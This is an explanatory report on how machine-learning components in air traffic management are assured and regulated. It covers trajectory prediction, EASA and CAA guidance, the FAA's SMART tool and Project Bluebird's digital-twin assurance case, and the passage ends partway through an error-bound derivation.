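# Assurance cases and validation evidence for machine learning in air traffic management

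## Air traffic management, machine learning and the assurance case

Air traffic management (ATM) is the set of services that keep aircraft apart and traffic flowing. The best known is air traffic control, in which licensed controllers watch aircraft on radar and give instructions to pilots. Other staff plan how much traffic will pass through each part of the sky over the coming hours. Engineers now use or propose machine learning in several of these services, so some parts of the system learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Before anyone relies on such a part, its developers have to show why it should be trusted. In aviation they often do this with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case.

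### One flight through en route airspace

A Boeing 737-800 is cruising over southern England at flight level 360. Flight levels are in hundreds of feet, so it is at about 36,000 feet. It is in en route airspace, which lies between the climb from one airport and the approach to another, and the London Area Control Centre is responsible for the aircraft.

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes this airspace as 32 interlocking blocks called sectors. The centre joins sectors into groups or splits them to balance the workload, and usually has 5 to 15 groups open at once. One tactical controller talks to all the aircraft in a group. A planning controller often sits alongside and agrees with neighbouring sectors how each flight will cross the boundary. This agreement, called a coordination, fixes the level, place and estimated time of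 the handover.

The 737 has to descend, so the tactical controller gives its pilots a clearance, which is an instruction or permission to change something such as level, heading or speed. "Descend now" requires the crew to start the descent at once, while "descend when ready", with a waypoint by which the aircraft must be level, lets them choose when to start. The controller's information on the aircraft's position, level, heading and speed refreshes about every six seconds. At 450 knots, the 737 covers three-quarters of a nautical mile in that time.

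Suppose a 737 is descending towards the level of another aircraft that is crossing its path. En route aircraft must typically stay either 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two airliners meeting head-on at 450 knots each would cover 5 nautical miles between them in 20 seconds, so the controller has to act long before they are close. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted a training course for British controllers into a test for software. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, they explain that trainees must do more than meet this minimum. Their clearances should keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. The controller might therefore clear the 737 only to a level 1,000 feet above the crossing aircraft and hold it there until the two have passed, so that they stay separated even if the radio fails in the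 meantime.

A conflict-detection tool projects each aircraft's path forward, compares the paths in pairs and alerts the controller when two aircraft would come too close. According to Carvell and colleagues, the tools in operation today only flag the conflict and show the predicted paths, and the controller works out what to do. As the 737 nears the edge of the sector, the controller tells its crew to call the next frequency, and the next controller takes over.

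### Where machine learning enters, and what an error could do

Conflict detection depends on a trajectory predictor, software that forecasts an aircraft's future position, level and speed. The usual baseline is the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), a performance model from the European organisation EUROCONTROL that computes climbs and descents from equations about thrust, drag and energy. A learned predictor can add corrections fitted to recorded flights to account for local procedures and airline practice. If the predictor forecasts a faster descent than the 737 would actually make, the display shows the 737 safely beneath the crossing aircraft when the two would really be at the same level. A controller who trusts the display may then approve the descent.

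Developers can also train a model to detect conflicts directly. If the model misses a conflict, the controller doesn't get a warning they may be relying on. If it raises too many false alarms, controllers start over time to ignore the true ones as well. Speech recognition could turn radio calls into text so that software can compare a pilot's readback with the clearance. If it transcribes "two four zero" as "two five zero", the level in the system is wrong by 1,000 feet, which is equal to the vertical separation minimum.

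Traffic-flow planning works on a longer timescale. On 21 September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, began using a tool called SMART around Washington. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to find congestion before it develops, according to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. By 10 November the FAA credited it with rerouting 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes each. AVweb calls SMART artificial intelligence without saying which methods it uses, so it is unclear how much of it is machine learning. A bad forecast from a tool like this could send too many flights towards one sector or into a storm. That would first cause delays and diversions, and then leave a controller with more traffic than is comfortable.

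AI agents are programs that choose instructions for aircraft. Some follow rules, some search for an optimal plan, and some learn by trial and error in simulation. An agent may propose a clearance for a controller to approve, or it may have the authority to issue the clearance itself, in which case an error goes straight to the aircraft. Carvell and colleagues know of no operational system that automates controllers' decisions in this way.

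SMART only advises. FAA specialists study its output and send recommendations to a national command centre, which passes them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to follow them. Phillip Buckendorf, whose company Air Space Intelligence built the tool, says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), "The machine never makes a decision." On 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en route centres. At a hearing on 1 December, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, Representative Hank Johnson asked for the benchmarks that would show the tool was ready to expand. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, replied that a safety officer was embedded in the work and that SMART ran separately from controllers' own systems, but he named no benchmark. His answer is a fair reason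 to expect that a bad recommendation would do limited harm, but it doesn't show how often the recommendations are bad.

A person between the software and the aircraft is a real safeguard, but its strength depends on whether that person has enough time and independent information to disagree with a recommendation. A manager considering a new route before departure can check the weather and call a colleague, whereas a tactical controller may have less than a minute. A conflict detector that only advises can also contribute to a collision by failing to issue an alert. Requiring a human to make every decision would not prevent this, because the controller would have no alert to assess.

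### Why a learned component is hard to assure

Engineers building conventional software specify what each part must do, write the code, and test it against the specification. A reviewer who reads the code can often find mistakes, such as a wrong sign or a forgotten case. This approach still works for large parts of a system that contains machine learning. Project Bluebird, a British research project, has built a digital twin of London's en route airspace, a virtual copy that can predict how traffic will move and can be updated with real traffic data. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) treat the twin's representation of real sectors and aircraft as ordinary software, with specifications and unit tests. They can also check the twin's copy of a training college's flight simulator against the simulator's original code.

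A real 737 has no source code to compare with. The twin's learned predictor gets its descents from flights that radar recorded between July and September 2019, and in that sense part of its specification is the data. When the data are wrong, so is the specification. Keane and colleagues give an example: the recording system can log a "descend when ready" clearance as "descend now" by default. A simulated aircraft given the logged clearance may start down at once when the real crew waited. Every line of the simulator's code could be correct and this would still happen. (The team's remedy is to measure the delay on radar and relabel the clearance.)

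The errors of a learned component are also repeatable. The same inputs produce the same wrong output on every workstation that runs the software, so a second copy gives no protection against the first copy's errors. A predictor that draws random samples will vary from run to run, but the same inputs always give the same distribution. Ordinary bugs are repeatable too, but nobody can list a learned component's errors in advance by inspecting it. They occur in particular combinations of aircraft type, level, wind and clearance, and inspecting the fitted numbers does not show which ones. Code review can confirm that the program adds and multiplies those numbers correctly, but little else.

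Designers can narrow the problem by building physics into the predictor. Bluebird's predictor keeps BADA's energy equations around the learned terms, which rules out many physically absurd descents but cannot rule out a flyable descent that is wrong for the airline in question. Finding those errors requires testing the predictor on real flights and then arguing that the results extend to flights outside the test.

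An assurance case sets that argument out where other people can attack it. Safety-critical industries have used such cases for decades, and the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK regulator, recommends them. Here is a very small one for the 737, with invented numbers:

- Claim: for Boeing 737-800s descending through London's en route airspace, the predicted level two minutes ahead is within 500 feet of the true level in at least 95% of cases.
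- Evidence: the developers ran the predictor on 2,000 recorded descents that they had kept out of its training data, and the error was within 500 feet in 1,940 of them.
- Assumption: the recorded descents are like those that the predictor will meet in service.

The evidence gives 97%, comfortably above the claim. A sceptical reader will question the assumption, because the recordings may all have come from one summer, or an airline may since have changed how its crews descend. The sixty failures also need examining. They might be scattered at random, or they might all involve one operator at one waypoint, in which case the predictor would be wrong there nearly every day. The case also does not show that 500 feet is accurate enough, which depends on how the predictions are used and needs a separate claim.

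### Accuracy, fidelity and uncertainty

Keane and colleagues define accuracy as how closely the twin matches the ground truth, and fidelity as how realistically it represents the airspace. Fidelity depends on whether the twin includes everything relevant, in enough detail, and is plausible, meaning that it obeys physical laws and its aircraft behave as real ones could.

Uncertainty is the spread of outcomes that the available information leaves open. Controllers do not know the aircraft's mass or how promptly the crew will respond. The journalists Karp and Iannotta report in *Aerospace America* that controllers also do not know the exact wind or how fast a pilot will climb or descend. Some of this is knowable in principle (the airline has a good figure for the mass), but controllers do not have it. A prediction that accounts for this uncertainty has to give a range or a probability distribution.

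A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose the 737 leaves flight level 360 the moment it gets its clearance and descends at a steady 2,000 feet per minute, or 200 feet per radar refresh. After three minutes it is at flight level 300.

One predictor's altitude estimates alternate between 100 feet too high and 100 feet too low at each refresh throughout a descent. Its altitude accuracy is excellent, because the error never exceeds a tenth of the vertical separation minimum. But the predicted aircraft repeatedly drops 400 feet in six seconds and then flies level for six seconds, so its rate of descent jumps between 4,000 feet per minute and zero. No airliner flies like that, and any tool that uses the predicted rate of descent will get meaningless values.

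Another predictor forecasts that the crew will wait a minute and then descend smoothly at 2,000 feet per minute. Its fidelity is good, because some crews do wait and an experienced controller would find nothing odd in the forecast. But this crew did not wait, so the accuracy on this flight is poor. After three minutes, the predicted altitude is flight level 320, which is 2,000 feet too high.

The second predictor could also give a range. If it gives flight levels 317 to 323 with 95% probability, the true level is far outside that range and the predictor looks overconfident. If it gives 295 to 345 with the same probability, the range contains the true level, but the controller must treat 5,000 feet of airspace as possibly occupied. One flight is not enough to tell whether either "95%" is right. Checking that requires collecting many descents and counting how often the stated range contains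 the true level. The predictor is calibrated if the stated probability matches the observed frequency.

Keane and colleagues consider uncertainty under both accuracy, where they ask how often a set of predictions includes the real trajectory, and fidelity, where they ask whether simulated flights differ from one another as much as real ones do. The relative importance of accuracy and fidelity depends on the application. A conflict alert needs the right level at the right time, while variety matters a great deal for training an AI agent. Pepper and colleagues argue that many machine-learning methods, if trained on traffic that always flies the same way, learn those exact trajectories and then perform poorly with real aircraft.

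### Project Bluebird

Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, the UK's leading provider of air traffic services, the Alan Turing Institute in London and the University of Exeter. NATS funds it jointly with UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body, and gives growing demand for airspace as the reason for the work. The project's digital twin lets researchers train and test AI agents for tactical control without putting anyone at risk. Karp and Iannotta described a live trial, planned for 2026, in which an agent receives real-time traffic data and instructs simulated aircraft inside the twin while controllers handle the real ones. The Turing Institute told them that a fully autonomous controller would take a very long time to regulate, and that the project would afterwards turn to nearer-term uses, possibly including advice to human controllers. NATS (2026) has already used the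 twin technology in choosing trainee controllers. Keane and colleagues published an assurance case for the twin as a training and testing ground. They argue for its accuracy and fidelity, leave safety to later work, and do not yet claim to have assured the twin even for that role. The case still matters to agent developers, because keeping aircraft apart in the twin shows only that an agent can manage aircraft that fly as the simulated ones do.

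## What regulators require before a machine-learning component is used

An air traffic service provider in Europe that wants to use a learned trajectory predictor is legally required to justify the change to its regulator, as it is for any other change. The requirements written specifically for machine learning are still guidance or drafts. They indicate what a regulator is likely to ask for, but a provider can depart from them without breaking the law.

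### The duty to justify a change

Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373 sets common requirements for providers of air traffic management and air navigation services. The UK kept its own version when it left the EU, so NATS has much the same duties. The regulation covers changes to the "functional system", meaning the people, procedures and equipment (including software) that together deliver a service. Replacing BADA with a learned predictor inside a conflict-detection tool is such a change, and so is putting a retrained version of the predictor into service a year later.

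The provider making the change must produce the safety argument. It notifies its regulator and then carries out a safety assessment, in which it sets the scope of the change, identifies hazards, chooses and justifies safety criteria, analyses the risks against them, and decides what to monitor afterwards. The result must be a complete, documented and valid argument, in effect a safety case, that the criteria are appropriate and that the changed system will meet them and continue to do so. The provider keeps this duty when it buys a model from another company, though it can hardly fulfil it without that company's evidence.

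Organisations that supply a service to air traffic control, such as surveillance data, carry out a narrower assessment called a safety support assessment. They must show that their service behaves as specified, and only as specified, in a stated context. They do not have to argue that aircraft will stay apart, because that depends on how controllers use the service.

The regulator then decides whether to review the argument. It weighs how severe the consequences could be and how likely the argument is to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider. A machine-learning component that helps separate aircraft is likely to rank high on both. The provider must have the argument whether or not the regulator reviews it, but if the regulator does, the provider needs approval before putting the change into service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) intends to simplify these assessment rules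 and plans a new proposal in 2027, according to its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026).

Since 2023 the EU has also had separate rules for ground equipment, in Regulations 2023/1768 and 2023/1769. An organisation that designs equipment to help controllers separate aircraft must obtain a certificate for it from EASA. A learned conflict detector could therefore need this certificate as well as the provider's argument for using it at a particular centre. These rules came after Brexit and do not bind British providers.

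### Software assurance levels

Nobody can show by testing alone that a complicated program will fail less than once in, say, ten million hours. Aviation engineers therefore also control the software's development process, and demand more rigour where a failure could do more harm. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, has published two such schemes for ground systems. ED-153 has four software assurance levels and ED-109A has six, with level 1 the most demanding in both.

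The assurance level depends on how bad the effect of a software failure could be and how likely the failure is to lead to that effect, given the other safeguards. For example, a conflict detector whose missed conflicts a controller would usually spot could get a less demanding level than an AI agent whose clearances go straight to pilots. At the more demanding levels, developers have to write more detailed requirements, test the code more thoroughly and have more of the work checked independently. The level sets how much evidence about the development the provider should have, rather than a failure rate for the software.

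Part of that evidence is of little use for a learned component. Testers of conventional software can measure what fraction of the code their tests have run, and any code that hasn't run shows that they have missed a case. A few simulated descents might run every line of a neural network's code, because the same lines multiply and add numbers for every flight. Full coverage would then be almost no evidence that the network predicts an unusual descent correctly.

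In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) sets out its expectations for ground systems in CAP 670. In the section on software, the CAA asks for arguments and evidence that the safety requirements are valid, that the software satisfies them, that developers can trace each requirement through the design, that other functions don't interfere with the safety functions, and that all the evidence belongs to the version in service. The last point is easy to overlook in machine learning, because retraining can change every fitted parameter in a model without changing its code. The old test results then belong to the earlier version.

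### EASA's guidance on machine learning

EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is for applicants in every area of aviation that EASA regulates, but EASA warns that it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". Following it does not guarantee approval. Until formal rules exist, applicants and authorities can use it to agree on what evidence an approval will need.

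How much of the guidance applies depends partly on what the AI does relative to the person using it. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) distinguishes these levels:

- At Level 1, the AI assists a person. It may improve the information on a controller's screen, as a learned trajectory predictor would, or suggest a decision for the controller to take.
- At Level 2, the AI takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight. It may carry out a task that the controller has assigned to it, or work with the controller on a shared problem.
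- At Level 3, the AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

Level 0 covers automation with no direct user and no link to a decision. Issue 02 covers Levels 1 and 2. The levels describe authority and are separate from the software assurance levels, so a Level 1 tool can still need rigorous development if controllers rely on it heavily. EASA also says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because that person needs a workable role, with training, alerts and a means of overriding the system.

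The guidance has four parts. The first is the applicant's analysis of the application, including its intended use, safety, security and ethics. The second, AI assurance, covers development and the explanations that engineers need. The third, human factors, covers the people who will use the system. The fourth, safety risk mitigation, covers the risk that remains when developers cannot explain or verify the model as fully as they would like. One such mitigation would be an independent monitor that falls back to BADA when a learned prediction looks implausible.

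Most of the technical work is part of what EASA calls learning assurance. This aims to find and correct errors in the data and in the learning process, and to show that the model performs well on inputs it was not trained on.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They go down the left side from requirements to code, and up the right side from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system. Machine learning adds another descent and ascent, because developers must verify the trained model and then verify it again once they have turned it into operational software. The drawing becomes a W. For the predictor of Boeing 737 descents, the steps would run roughly like this:

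1. Set the requirements. The developers state what the predictor must do, how well, and in which operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which it is meant to work. The domain might be 737-800s descending through London's en route airspace within a stated range of winds. This step must produce requirements for the model and for its data, with a plan for checking them.

2. Manage the data. The developers collect recorded flights, label and clean them, and divide them into three sets. They fit the model to the training set, use the validation set to choose between candidate models, and keep the test set aside until the end. They must produce the three sets, a record of where the data came from and what anyone did to them, and evidence that they are correct and cover the domain. If the domain includes winter winds and every recording comes from summer, this step should expose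 the gap.

3. Plan the learning. The developers choose a type of model, a training algorithm and the measure of error that training will minimise, and give their reasons. The output is a description full enough for another team to repeat the training. It should also say how they will show that performance carries over from the training data to new flights.

4. Train the model. A model that is too simple will miss real patterns, such as one airline's habit of descending late. One that is too flexible will learn accidents of particular flights. The developers must produce the trained model, its results on the training and validation sets, and a record of how they struck this balance.

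5. Verify the trained model. Now they use the test set. They also check whether small changes in the inputs cause large changes in the prediction, and how the model copes with unusual or faulty inputs, such as a missing wind forecast. This step must produce a report on performance, stability and robustness that includes the model's known limitations.

6. Implement the model. Researchers may have trained it on powerful computers with high numerical precision, while the control centre's hardware is different. The developers convert the trained model into an "inference model" that can run there. They must deliver the software and an account of what the conversion might have changed.

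7. Verify the inference model and integrate it. The developers repeat the important tests on the operational hardware and then test the predictor inside the conflict-detection tool. They must show that the performance found in the fifth step survived.

8. Check the data and the learning independently, then the requirements. People who did not do the original work review whether the data were adequate and the learning sound. The final product is a trail from each requirement to the result that satisfies it.

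In the previous section's small assurance case for the 737, the developers assumed that the recorded descents were like those in service. Under this process, they would have to justify that assumption when they choose the data, and a second group would have to review it. Following the process does not make a weak model good, so the test results matter as much as the paperwork.

One use case in EASA's concept paper closely resembles this example. It applies EASA's objectives to a machine-learning trajectory-prediction aid that estimates rates of climb and descent. EASA describes its use cases as partial applications of the guidance, so they are illustrations, not approvals that a developer could copy.

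### From guidance to European rules

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law, but it applies to air traffic management indirectly. Section 2 of its Chapter III sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, covering risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Aviation already has its own Basic Regulation, (EU) 2018/1139, and lawmakers did not want two competing sets of technical rules. Article 108 of the AI Act therefore amended the Basic Regulation to require the European Commission to take the Section 2 requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components. Providers will find their detailed duties in those aviation rules, once the Commission has written them.

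In June 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, gave final approval to a package of simplifications to the AI Act, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). An earlier draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), would amend the Basic Regulation as well as the AI Act.

EASA's first step towards the detailed rules is NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. A Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) is a draft on which EASA seeks comments before making a decision (EASA, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*). This one proposes "detailed specifications" for trustworthy AI, known as DS.AI, and suggests ways of complying with them. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. EASA expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety and to allow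 the same framework to extend to other areas of aviation later.

*How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on the drone-pilot website 120magl, describes the draft in more detail, though it is no substitute for the legal wording. It says applicants would classify hazards from H1, where people could die, to H5, where safety is unaffected. They would combine this class with the hazard's likelihood per hour of operation to get an assurance level from AL2 to AL6. The draft would exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that learn while in operation, and combinations of machine learning with logic-based AI where the effect on safety is high. The absence of AL1 is consistent with the first exclusion, since the strictest level would normally apply to software that could cause a catastrophe. A tool that suggests how to resolve a conflict would have to explain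 its suggestion to the controller and let the controller override it at once.

If 120magl describes the draft's exclusions correctly, they are sensibly cautious. Developers of a conflict detector would get requirements to work towards, but anyone who wants an AI agent to control traffic by itself would have to wait.

The public comment period closed on 10 March 2026. Six months later, EASA had still not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The agency plans to adopt the specifications by its own decision in 2027. Under that plan, the specifications will still be generic, and the rules for each part of aviation will have to define when a provider must use them.

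Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA had promised another proposal for 2026 to do that. The agency's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list Regulation 2017/373 and both regulations on ground equipment among the texts to amend. The proposal had not appeared by 2 December 2026, and the three public NPAs that EASA had issued that year deal with aerodromes, environmental standards and large aeroplanes. EASA consults only selected organisations on some drafts, but it had planned a public consultation for this one. The general duty to justify a change therefore remains the binding requirement for a learned component in European air traffic management, and providers have to work out with their regulator how the concept paper's objectives help them to meet it.

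### Britain, the United States and the industry standard

The CAA's response to AI, CAP 3064, published in 2024, is a strategy and not a set of technical requirements. The CAA builds its approach on five principles that the British government proposed for all regulators in 2023: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The principles list subjects for a developer to address, but they are less specific than EASA's steps for data and learning. A British provider has to satisfy the UK version of Regulation 2017/373 and can use CAP 670 to organise its software evidence. It may also use EASA's objectives as a checklist, but EASA has no authority to approve the result in the UK. Project Bluebird's claims about data and predictions partly overlap with those objectives.

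The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, is also a plan rather than a regulation. The FAA proposes to work within existing aviation safety processes, start with lower-risk uses, and rely on industry standards where it can. It asks people not to describe AI as if it were a person, because doing so blurs who is responsible for the system. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, whose behaviour is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Developers can test learned AI before release, but learning AI needs some form of assurance that continues during operation.

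NATS is a separate organisation from the CAA, but the FAA both runs American air traffic control and oversees its safety, through different offices. The operator and the safety overseer of a tool such as SMART therefore belong to the same agency.

Both EASA and the FAA hope to rely on a standard that EUROCAE is writing with SAE International, an American standards body. It will be numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The joint committee intends it to cover ground systems as well as airborne ones, so it could be used in air traffic management. The committee has concentrated first on models trained on labelled examples before use. In the 2024 concept paper, EASA described the standard as still in development. Waller's slides from November 2025, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list the committee among EASA's partners but cite no finished document, and EASA's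 paper of September 2026 mentions no published edition. This indirect evidence suggests that developers should not yet count on the standard to settle what their regulator will accept. Even after the standard is published, EASA would have to recognise it as a way of complying with European rules.

### What the guidance leaves open

EASA asks applicants to choose performance measures and justify the levels they need. It does not specify, for example, that a trajectory predictor must be within 500 feet 95% of the time, or that a conflict detector may miss one conflict in a thousand. A universal figure would make little sense for such different uses, but without one, two providers could follow the same guidance for the same kind of tool and settle on different thresholds. A regulator would need to understand both arguments to know whether either threshold was too lax.

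It is unclear how these documents apply to digital twins. A twin such as Bluebird's does not control real aircraft, so the rules for operational systems fit it poorly, even when developers rely on it to test an AI agent. The closest guidance is EASA's position on tools in its 2026 paper. A tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but anyone who relies on the output without such checks should qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. On that principle, a twin that produces millions of simulated encounters would need strong evidence to support its use, because nobody could check every encounter by hand. The draft DS.AI may not provide a way to establish that evidence, since 120magl reports that it also excludes AI verification tools without independent human checks.

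An AI agent that controls a sector without supervision would be Level 3, which Issue 02 does not cover. Many researchers train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed an Issue 03 that covers Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules), and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal is a draft, and the final version would be non-binding guidance.

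EASA left large language models, which generate text and underlie most chatbots, out of Issue 02 and intended to add them later. Waller's slides class them as hybrid AI, a category that the draft DS.AI would exclude where the effect on safety is high. When EASA announced Issue 03, it named reinforcement learning and symbolic AI among the additions, but not language models. At its conference that September, it was still treating language models as a subject for research. A provider that wanted to use a language model to draft clearances would find little in the current guidance on how to assure it.

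A model that keeps learning in service is harder still to fit into these rules. The provider must argue that the changed system will continue to meet its safety criteria, and the CAA wants evidence about the exact version in use. If the predictor adjusts itself after every descent, each adjustment creates a new version, to which tests of earlier versions do not strictly apply. Developers can avoid this by collecting data from new flights, retraining the model offline and releasing it as a new change. However, the predictor may then be out of date for weeks or months after an airline alters how its crews descend.

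## How an assurance case is built, claim by claim

Regulation 2017/373 requires a provider to produce a complete, documented and valid argument, but lets the provider decide how to set it out. Many safety engineers draw the argument as a tree, with the statement they want to defend at the top, narrower supporting claims branching out below, and test results and other evidence at the bottom. A reader can follow the branches up from any test result to see what it is supposed to prove, or down from the top to find branches that end without evidence.

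### The parts of the tree

The usual way to draw these trees is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s and a group of its users now maintains. The definition in the Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) requires a case to show that a system "will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment". A case that holds for software used to train controllers therefore does little to show that the same software will work as intended in a control room.

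Project Bluebird uses a simpler relative of GSN called Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA), for which there is a free online tool. According to the Alan Turing Institute, TEA cases are less expressive than others but, it hopes, easier to understand. The method has seven elements. The small invented case for 737 descents in the first section can illustrate all of them:

- The goal claim is the statement at the top, for example that the predictor is accurate enough to help controllers with descending 737s.
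- Context fixes what the words in a claim mean. It would define the airspace, the type of aircraft and the help that controllers expect.
- A strategy explains how the team has divided a claim into narrower ones, perhaps by phase of flight. It asserts nothing about the system itself.
- A property claim is one of those narrower statements, such as the claim that at least 95% of predicted levels would be within 500 feet.
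- Evidence is whatever supports a claim. Here it is the result on 2,000 recorded descents.
- An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but does not support, such as that the recorded descents resemble those in service.
- A justification gives the reason for a choice, for example why the team tested predictions two minutes ahead and not ten.

GSN has the same elements under slightly different names. Every claim, at any level of the tree, is a "goal", and a reference to evidence is a "solution". Each element has its own shape, and there are separate arrows for support and context. This distinction is useful because a definition does not support a claim. If a team writes "the radar data are accurate" in a context box, a reader may take it as background, although it is a claim that needs evidence. The Assurance Case Working Group lists misuse of context and "leaps of faith" among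 common errors.

Assumptions can also mark a boundary between organisations. Adelard, which makes software for writing assurance cases, suggests using them for matters that another party handles. The developer of a predictor might assume that the radar feed meets its specification, because the feed's supplier has to show that separately. Somebody must still check that the supplier has done so.

### The Bluebird case from the top

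The Bluebird twin represents UK en route airspace and a course called Basic Training. The goal claim is that the twin "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". Keane and colleagues attach six pieces of context to this claim, C1 to C6, one for each term a reader might misunderstand.

"En route UK airspace" (C1) is the airspace the London Area Control Centre controls between flight levels 195 and 660. The digital twin has only a simplified version of the busier airspace below, where flights arrive at and leave the London airports. Military and police aircraft are out of scope unless they affect civil traffic. "UK Basic Training" (C2) covers the course for trainee controllers, including its artificial sector, Medway, and its flight simulator. C3 describes the twin and its predictors. C4 and C5 define sufficient fidelity and sufficient accuracy but give no figures.

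The intended use (C6) is to estimate what would happen if aircraft received particular clearances, so that developers can train and test AI agents. This wording excludes assessing applicants for controller training, which NATS did in autumn 2025 on BLADE, a platform built from the Bluebird twin. Recruiters want scores that predict how well a person will do at the training college, and the Bluebird case contains no claim about that. NATS expects to know more once the first group has been through the college. A case for BLADE could reuse some of Bluebird's evidence about simulated aircraft, but it would need its own goal.

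Below the goal, the team divides the argument into four strategies that follow the path of the data. A pipeline first cleans and combines recorded radar tracks, clearances, flight plans and weather into what the team calls curated data. The twin then turns these into virtual sectors and aircraft, and can replay the recorded traffic. A trajectory predictor takes over where aircraft have to respond to new clearances, and AI agents use the result. The four strategies contain eleven top-level property claims between them:

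| Strategy | Property claims | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| S1: data pipeline | P1: the curated data have enough fidelity and relevance. P2: they have enough quality and integrity. | The real world |
| S2: virtual environment | P3: the twin represents real-world data well enough. P4: it replays trajectories accurately enough. P5: it generates good enough synthetic data. | The curated data |
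| S3: trajectory predictor | P6: the copy of the college simulator matches college data. P7: the mean predictions match real-world data. P8: the probabilistic predictor quantifies uncertainty well enough. | The replay, or the college's records for P6 |
| S4: AI agents | P9: the two-way connection with agents preserves accuracy and fidelity. P10: the twin's users can assess agents on key performance measures. P11: agents can explain their plans well enough. | Messages sent and received for P9; controllers' performance and judgement for P10 and P11 |

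P10 is ambiguous. As worded, it is about measurement, so it would still hold if an agent failed every exercise, as long as the twin recorded the failures correctly. But in explaining the claim, Keane and colleagues also require agents to meet the measures set for human controllers. That requirement is about the agents, although the goal is about the twin. A good twin ought to be able to show that an agent performs badly, so the team would do better to separate the claim about measurement from the requirement that agents pass.

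The published case is an outline, with detailed evidence for only two narrower claims. The team plans to publish the whole tree on the TEA platform and keep revising it there.

### One branch, from the goal to a number

One detailed example is a branch about the Boeing 737-800. It starts at the goal, G1, and goes through the trajectory-predictor strategy, S3, to property claim P8, that the probabilistic predictor quantifies uncertainty well enough. The team divides P8 by type of manoeuvre and then by type of aircraft. One resulting claim, P8.1.1, is that the predictor captures the relevant distributions for descending 737-800s, meaning that a large set of simulated descents should vary in the same way as a large set of real ones.

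The evidence labelled E8.1.1a compares the airspeeds in the two sets. Three assumptions come with it, and each has a justification:

- Airspeed is a relevant quantity to compare. The model learns it directly, and it indicates how far an aircraft will travel.
- Two statistical distances are suitable measures. One, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The other, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount by which one would have to shift the simulated speeds to reproduce the real ones.
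- There is no fixed threshold for failure. BADA gives one trajectory where the predictor gives many, so the team cannot use it as a benchmark here, and a reasonable threshold would depend on the aircraft type and the amount of data.

For the upper part of the descent, the distances are 0.159 and 2.73 knots. The branch ends there and gives no basis for judging whether 0.159 is small enough, so the evidence cannot yet settle whether the fidelity is "sufficient". The TEA Platform's *Element Types Guide* describes property claims as specific and testable. P8.1.1 is specific, but testing it requires a result that would count as failure, and the branch doesn't define one.

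Other branches do have thresholds. The mean predictions under P7 must at least beat BADA. For P6, instructors at the training college suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, because they thought smaller errors would hardly affect the conflicts in an exercise. A language model that writes synthetic traffic scenarios must score 100% on basic tests of whether it followed the request. The instructors' limits are the most informative because they are based on how the exercises are used. Beating BADA shows an improvement on the usual tool, but that improvement may not be enough for training an agent.

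Pepper and colleagues suggest that statistical distances would let developers show compliance with thresholds that a regulator sets in future. EASA's guidance, which the team used in writing the case, leaves the choice of threshold to the applicant. The team may therefore have to propose one itself. (Readers who follow this branch through both papers should also watch the labels: the evidence on the time taken to reach the bottom of a descent is E8.1.3 in one and E8.1.1c in the other.)

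### Each layer checked against the one before

The team compares the curated data with the world, the replay with the curated data, and the predictions with the replay. This helps to locate faults, because a bad prediction could come from the recordings, the twin's simplifications or the predictor. Keane and colleagues caution that each strategy is conditional on the previous one.

Take one aircraft at one moment. Let *w* be its true horizontal position, *c* its position in the curated data, *r* its position in the replay and *p* its predicted position. Write *d(p, r)* for the distance between the predicted and replayed positions, and so on. The error that matters in the end is *d(p, w)*, the distance between the prediction and the truth. A straight line from *p* to *w* can't be longer than a route that passes through *r* and *c*, so

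$$d(p,w) \le d(p,r) + d(r,c) + d(c,w).$$

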